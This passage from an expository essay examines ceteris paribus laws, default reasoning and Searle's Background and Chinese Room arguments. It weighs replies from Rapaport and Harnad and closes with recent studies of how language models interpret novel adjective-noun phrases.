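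Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey replied in 1995 that the clause is like a cheque. Someone who claims that, other things being equal, As are Bs is promising that whenever an A isn't a B, some independent factor explains why, and that there is evidence for that factor besides the failure itself. If your car doesn't start and you blame the battery, you can check whether the headlights work. If you blame a gremlin, and your only evidence for it is that the car didn't start, you haven't kept the promise.

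This test makes the clause more than an excuse, but it still lets through claims that aren't laws. Earman and Roberts consider the supposed law that, other things being equal, spherical objects conduct electricity. A rubber ball doesn't, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists can confirm that structure independently. The supposed law therefore passes the test, even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. The test can also be too strict, because some failures happen by chance and have no further explanation.

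Lange's answer relies on what scientists learn in their training. Economists know which kinds of interference matter to them, and they can ignore the possibility that a comet will destroy the economy. He contrasts this with a runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds another condition after each failure, such as "except on this track". Nobody could tell beforehand what she was claiming, whereas economists largely agree on what would count as an excuse.

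Circumscription avoids the charge of emptiness in a different way. "Birds fly unless they are abnormal" implies nothing about Tweety until the second step, which assumes that he is normal. The method then predicts that he flies, which could be false. But it doesn't require an explanation when a prediction fails. In McCarthy's draft, a bird called Tom that can't fly becomes another exception. A program with the rule "birds are blue" could treat every sparrow it came across as an exception and still predict that the next bird would be blue. Pietroski and Rey's condition would at least require a reason for each brown sparrow, although a sparrow's pigments might supply one. A method for reasoning with defaults therefore doesn't settle which defaults are worth having.

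### Recognising an exception

A program can use a default without a list of exceptions, but it must still detect an exception when one occurs. For example, a restaurant's program might treat an order as carried out once the waiter has brought the dish, unless something is abnormal. This rule doesn't need to mention concrete, but if the waiter brings a steak encased in concrete, the program will count the order as complete unless its facts imply that something is abnormal. McCarthy acknowledges that such conclusions are correct only if people have taken all the relevant facts into account.

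The program could identify this exception, which no one had foreseen, without a fact about steaks in concrete. It might combine the general facts that customers want to eat what they order, that they can't eat what they can't reach, and that nobody can reach through concrete. These facts have exceptions, since a customer might order a steak for an art exhibition, but the program could treat them as defaults too. This wouldn't resolve Searle's doubt about whether any finite set of facts is enough.

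Even if the program had the right facts, it would have to use them at the right time. It could check everything it knew whenever a waiter delivered a dish, but that might take too long. Checking only for the most common problems, such as a missing side dish, would be faster but might miss the concrete. People accept a similar risk. Most drivers turn the key without inspecting the exhaust pipe, and if the car doesn't start, they may try several times before thinking to look there.

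## Do these arguments show that symbol manipulation cannot be understanding?

A program that counts a steak encased in concrete as a completed order lacks some knowledge that waiters have, or fails to use it. This fault doesn't show that no program could understand what a steak is. Neither the No Peeking Principle nor Searle's argument about the Background supports that conclusion without further premises.

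### The missing premises

An argument that starts from the No Peeking Principle might go like this:

1. Theories of how concepts combine leave out what people have learned from pet birds.
2. A symbol system can contain only what such a theory includes.
3. Nothing can understand "pet bird" without that knowledge.
4. So no symbol system can understand "pet bird".

Rips's principle supports only the first step. The second step is false because a pet shop's database is a symbol system and can contain the line "pet birds: cage". Rips restricted only what theorists may use to explain one mental process, so his principle doesn't limit what a mind or a machine may store. The third step is doubtful because a child who has never heard of birdcages can know what a pet bird is.

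An argument that starts from the Background needs different premises:

1. Nobody can finish writing down the Background.
2. A symbol system can have only the knowledge that somebody has written down for it.
3. Nothing can understand a sentence without the Background.
4. So no symbol system can understand a sentence.

Searle's examples make the first step plausible. But the second ignores systems that learn. A spam filter can work out from examples which combinations of words are suspicious, although nobody ever gave it a list. Someone could make the premise stronger and claim that no set of rules, written or learned, could do the work of the Background. The regress of assumptions doesn't prove that, and human brains somehow manage with a finite number of neurons. (They may not do it by following rules, of course.)

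The third step is also ambiguous. If it means that understanding requires some of the Background, a machine with part of it might understand some sentences. If it means that understanding requires all of the Background, then people who have never heard of turf farms don't understand "cut the grass".

### The Chinese Room

Searle argued directly that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, but in a different argument. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories, including questions about things the stories left out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program as the Script Applier Mechanism.

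In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they answer that he didn't. This isn't in the story, but they infer it from what they know about restaurants. Schank's program could give the same answer because he had supplied it with a "script", a stored representation of that kind of knowledge.

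Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third batch with more rules. The rules also tell him which symbols to pass back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third a set of questions and the symbols he returns answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. But he identifies the symbols only by their shapes and doesn't know that any of them are about hamburgers.

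In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle has "everything that artificial intelligence can put into me by way of a program", and he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the program doesn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

According to Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Searle later reduced the argument to three axioms:

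1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In other words, rules about the form of symbols don't give the symbols a meaning.
2. Minds have semantic contents. People's thoughts are about things.
3. The form of a program's operations completely defines the program.

It follows that running a program is never enough by itself for having a mind. Most of the dispute is about the first axiom, which the Chinese room story is supposed to support.

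Searle denies that a machine could understand something solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be thinking machines, and he allows that people might build an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain.

### Why the two arguments are separate

Searle used restaurant examples in both arguments. In the first, he argues that nobody could list everything a customer takes for granted when ordering a steak, so any script would be incomplete. In the Chinese Room, he supposes instead that the man already has whatever he needs to answer every question. Adding facts about concrete or birdcages would therefore only give him more shapes to match.

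| | Background argument | Chinese Room |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's claim | Nobody can write down all the knowledge behind a sentence | A program that had all this knowledge still wouldn't understand the sentence |
| What would refute it | A finite set of rules that covers every case | A good reason to think that running the right program is enough |

Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. Finishing the script would refute the Background argument, but the man in the room still wouldn't know any Chinese. The Chinese Room argument would be wrong if running the right program were enough for understanding, though writing that program by hand might still be impossible.

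A critic could object that the arguments conflict, because if nobody can write down the Background, nobody can write a rule book good enough for the Chinese room. Searle can answer that he only supposes such a book exists, to show that following it wouldn't produce understanding. That is a legitimate way to argue, but it relies on people's judgments about a book that couldn't exist if Searle is right about the Background.

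### Does the whole system understand?

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, strengthens this reply with an older example. In 1959, Hartley Rogers explained what a computer is by describing a man in a box who receives numbers through a slot, follows written instructions and passes out the results. The man is only the logical component, and the computer is the man, the instructions and the box together. Rapaport points out that nobody expects a computer's processor to understand what it is doing. We also say that a person understands English, not that a part of their brain does. So the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the system is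 ignorant of it too.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand it either, because it is just a part of him.

But a part can do things that the whole can't do in its own right. A laptop can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console can play games that the laptop's other software can't open. Similarly, the memorised program might understand Chinese while the man's ordinary English-speaking mind does not. Chalmers reports that many people think Searle confuses two systems that are in the same place.

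Searle considers this possibility and finds it absurd. He argues that the man's English-speaking part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. His opponents dispute this. If someone asked in Chinese what hamburgers are, the Chinese part would give an excellent answer. Searle would reply that this can't settle the matter, since he designed the example to question whether good answers are evidence of understanding.

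Searle is right that his opponents can't just insist that the system understands. The systems reply removes his reason for denying this without giving a reason to believe it. Intuition doesn't help much either. As Chalmers notes, a man working by hand might need days, months or even years to produce a single answer, and nobody has experience of talking to such a system.

In another reply, the program copies every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the man open and close valves according to the rules. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the program copies only the pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to cause understanding. He says that beings with a different chemistry, such as Martians, might have this power too, and that this is an empirical question, like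 whether something chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But biologists can say what chlorophyll does, while Searle doesn't say what neurons do that the pipes couldn't.

### Could relations among symbols be enough?

Rapaport also offers a positive account of how a program could understand. Semantics is normally about relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for, while syntax is about relations within a single set. If a system builds its own representations of things, and of the relations between words and things, then the word "hamburger", the representation of hamburgers and the link between them are all inside the system. The relation between two sets has become a relation within one. Rapaport calls his theory syntactic semantics because it treats semantic relations as syntactic ones.

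He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who argues that people may represent numbers as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals meaning, but the brain represents all three with the same kind of neurons.

Rapaport applies the theory to Helen Keller, who grew up deaf and blind. She believed the key to learning language was her discovery that everything has a name. On his account, this discovery let her sort the contents of her mind into words, things and the naming relations between them. A computer can do something similar. In SNePS, the knowledge-representation program he uses, one node in a network stands for the concept people express with "humans", another for the concept they express with "mammals", and a third for the belief that humans are mammals.

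Keller is an imperfect example because she could feel the things whose names she was learning, while the man in the room has nothing that connects the Chinese symbols to things. Rapaport would answer that touch only adds to what is already in the mind. In his view, people have direct access only to their internal representations of things, so if representations are enough for people, they should be enough for a computer.

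His theory also suggests how a symbol system could use what Hampton calls extensional feedback. When people describe pet birds, they consult their memories of parrots and budgerigars, not the birds themselves. A program could search its own representations of particular pet birds, find that most of them have a link to "cage", and add that link to its general representation. It would have peeked at its information about pet birds by manipulating symbols. So extensional feedback isn't evidence that people do something symbol systems can't.

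### Do symbols need links to things?

The obvious objection to Rapaport is that his system is circular. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how symbols could get their meaning from anything but other meaningless symbols. He compares the problem to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more words you don't know.

Rapaport replies that the brain is as closed as a system of symbols. Everything people learn through their senses ends up as neurons firing, and somehow that is enough for understanding. He adds that even a dictionary can contain pictures.

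But the brain is closed only in the sense that all its information is in one place. Eyes and ears still connect it to the world, and those connections may help give thoughts their meaning. Without them, a pattern of symbols could fit more than one subject. If you replaced "humans" with "guppies" and "mammals" with "fish" throughout a small network, the links between its nodes would stay the same. A bigger network would fit fewer subjects, but it is hard to see how the pattern alone could rule out every alternative. Rapaport is willing to accept some indeterminacy, but someone who thinks that "guppy" definitely means guppies will want more than the pattern to fix its meaning.

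Harnad proposes that symbols get their meaning from the senses. In his model, a system first learns to recognise categories from sensory input and attaches names to them. It can then combine these names to describe other things. A system that could recognise birds and cages, for example, could learn from words alone what a caged bird is. The rules for manipulating the names would no longer depend only on their arbitrary shapes, because each name would also be connected to what the system can recognise.

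Searle had already considered a similar idea, which he called the robot reply. If a computer controlled a robot with a camera and limbs, perhaps it would understand what its symbols meant. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this because he sees only symbols.

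Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the robot is ignorant. But Searle also argues, more convincingly, that anyone who adds a camera has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Harnad would agree. If Harnad is right, a system that manipulates symbols only according to their form can't understand anything, but one that also has the right connections to the world might.

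Rips's remark that a complete story about meaning will probably need "external causal connections" puts him on Harnad's side of this dispute. Harnad thinks the connection starts with what a system can sense, while Rips's remark would also allow longer causal chains, such as one that runs through a gardener who told you about dahlias.

A causal connection isn't enough for understanding. Smoke reliably causes a smoke alarm to beep, but the alarm doesn't understand what smoke is. Searle makes a similar point about thermostats, which McCarthy had said could have beliefs. If thermostats have beliefs, Searle argues, then minds are everywhere, and the theory can't explain what is special about minds.

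The most promising view therefore combines Harnad's idea with Rapaport's. Connections to the world would determine what each symbol stands for, and relations among the symbols would determine what the system can do with them. A system with both could tell smoke from steam, infer that there may be a fire and explain why that is dangerous.

Searle would still not accept this, because he has a different idea of what meaning is. Chalmers quotes him as saying that a brain kept alive in a vat could have exactly the same mental states as he has, though most of them would be false. If thoughts can have meaning without contact with the world, adding that contact can't give a machine meaning it lacks. By 1990, Searle also held that a mental state has meaning only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A supporter of Harnad or Rips can reject both claims, but no fact about programs will settle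 that disagreement over what meaning is.

### Language models and new phrases

Chalmers thinks Searle's argument is more plausible against traditional programs than against neural networks. In a traditional program, a single symbol such as ELEPHANT is supposed to stand for elephants, so Searle can fairly ask what gives it that meaning. In a neural network, a pattern of activity across many units stands for elephants. No single unit stands for anything, so someone who worked through each unit's calculations wouldn't expect to find meaning in them. However, Searle meant his argument to cover every program, including neural networks.

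Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Training on a sentence about birdcages adjusts the same numbers as training on a dictionary definition of "bird", so these models don't keep the meanings of words separate from facts about the world. The No Peeking Principle therefore doesn't describe how developers build them.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand anything. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people supply whatever connection the models' words have to the world. People also rely on each other for this connection, as when someone learns about elms from a gardener, but the learner has usually seen other trees.

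Testing what the models can do is easier. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, used 798 phrases and questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" Twelve people rated each phrase on a five-point scale. For the 180 phrases that never appeared in a large collection of web text, the language model Llama 3 70B's ratings diverged from people's by 0.17, where 0 means no difference. Its score for all the phrases together was the same. A simpler program that reasoned by analogy with familiar phrases scored 0.25 at best. Analogy works badly for "homemade money", because most homemade things are what their names suggest. Ross and colleagues conclude that the language model probably does more than draw analogies, and may combine the meanings of the two words.

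Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, tested emergent properties. They gave six models phrases such as "an apple on a toothpick" and asked for a property that the whole had but neither part did, such as being unstable. GPT-4o, one of the six models, rated how strongly the property applied to the phrase and to each part. The score was the phrase's rating minus the higher of the parts' ratings. OpenAI's o1 averaged 43.5 out of 100, and people averaged 49.2. When asked to name a property that the phrase had lost, such as crispness for a rotten apple, o1 scored 68.4 and people scored 58.6. Only five students took part, and the researchers reported their best results, so the comparison with people is rough. All the models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

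These results are evidence of competence. They also count against the premise that a symbol system can have only the knowledge that somebody has written into it as rules, since nobody gave Llama a rule about counterfeit scarves. But they can't refute the Chinese Room argument, because Searle already assumes that the answers are perfect. It may seem unfair to demand more than good answers from a machine, since we judge whether other people understand by their answers. Searle replies that he is asking what we mean when we say that other people understand, not how we know that they do.

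Rapaport cares how a system produces its answers, so for him evidence about that process is more relevant than a high score. A program that had stored an answer for every phrase would do very well on these tests without representing scarves or apples at all. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) examined the internal activity of several small models as well as their answers. One task was to judge whether a sentence about an "alleged thief" implies the same thing about a thief. A simple classifier could predict the correct judgement from the models' internal activity more often than chance, even though some of the models answered badly. A model can therefore represent information that its low score doesn't reflect, though Dhar, Peng and Søgaard point out that their result doesn't show whether the models use that information.
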